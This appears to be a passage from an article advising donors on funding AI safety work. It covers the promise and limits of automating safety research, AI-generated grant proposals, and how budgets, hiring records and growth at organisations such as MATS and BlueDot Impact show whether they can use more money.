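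Mathematics gives the most encouraging evidence so far for automating safety research, since OpenAI's model produced hundreds of results at a cost most funders could easily afford. But a computer can check a formal proof line by line, whereas an alignment method may pass every test on today's models and fail on a more capable one. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that AI can do the parts of safety research that end in a proof or a measurable score, but weaker evidence that it can decide which tests matter. Attendees at a 2026 summit on existential risk disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope.

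AI can also make choosing projects more work. Writing a plausible proposal with AI takes almost no effort, and Coefficient Giving automatically rejects submissions to Project Tailwind that appear to be AI-generated. If AI produces many more proposals and papers without making the good ones easier to recognise, experienced evaluators will become scarcer relative to the work they have to do.

Donors could use money well by funding automated research at teams that have well-defined questions, a reliable way to check answers and too little computing power. More computing power does little for a team that can't keep up with the results it already has.

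### What an organisation's records can show

To judge whether an organisation can use more money, donors can start with its budget. Large savings may mean that it can't find anything worth buying or is sensibly preparing for a fall in funding, so a donor should ask what the savings are for. A plan for two different budgets is more informative. Hazell describes asking applicants to expand one part of their work and shrink another. Their answers show what they would do with more money and how much thought they have given to it.

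Hiring records also help, but a large number of applicants doesn't necessarily mean that there are many more good people to hire. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, accepts only 4–7% of applicants, while Coefficient Giving received 1,500 applications and still wasn't convinced that it could fill its roles easily. A donor needs to know how good the best rejected candidates were. If MATS rejected people it considered as promising as those it accepted, more places would probably be worth funding. If quality fell sharply below the last person accepted, doubling the programme would mostly add weaker researchers and leave mentors with less time for each person.

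Past growth is useful to a donor who can compare it with results. MATS began as a student side project with a $250,000 grant in 2019 and five fellows in its first cohort. It now trains about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. It has clearly used a lot of money while keeping to its purpose, though some of those alumni would have entered the field anyway. Hazell chose it as an example of a successful grant, so its record is weak evidence of how often small projects grow this well.

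BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and makes grants, is growing much faster. According to Manifund, it went from 6 to 20 employees in six months and plans to have about 50 within another year. At least 70% of its staff had been there for six months or less when it announced the plan. It had made more than 1,200 grants in 2026, most of them small, so it can distribute money quickly. Whether it can use much more money well depends on how those grants turn out and on whether its early employees can manage so many new colleagues. A donor could make its next grant to BlueDot conditional on both.
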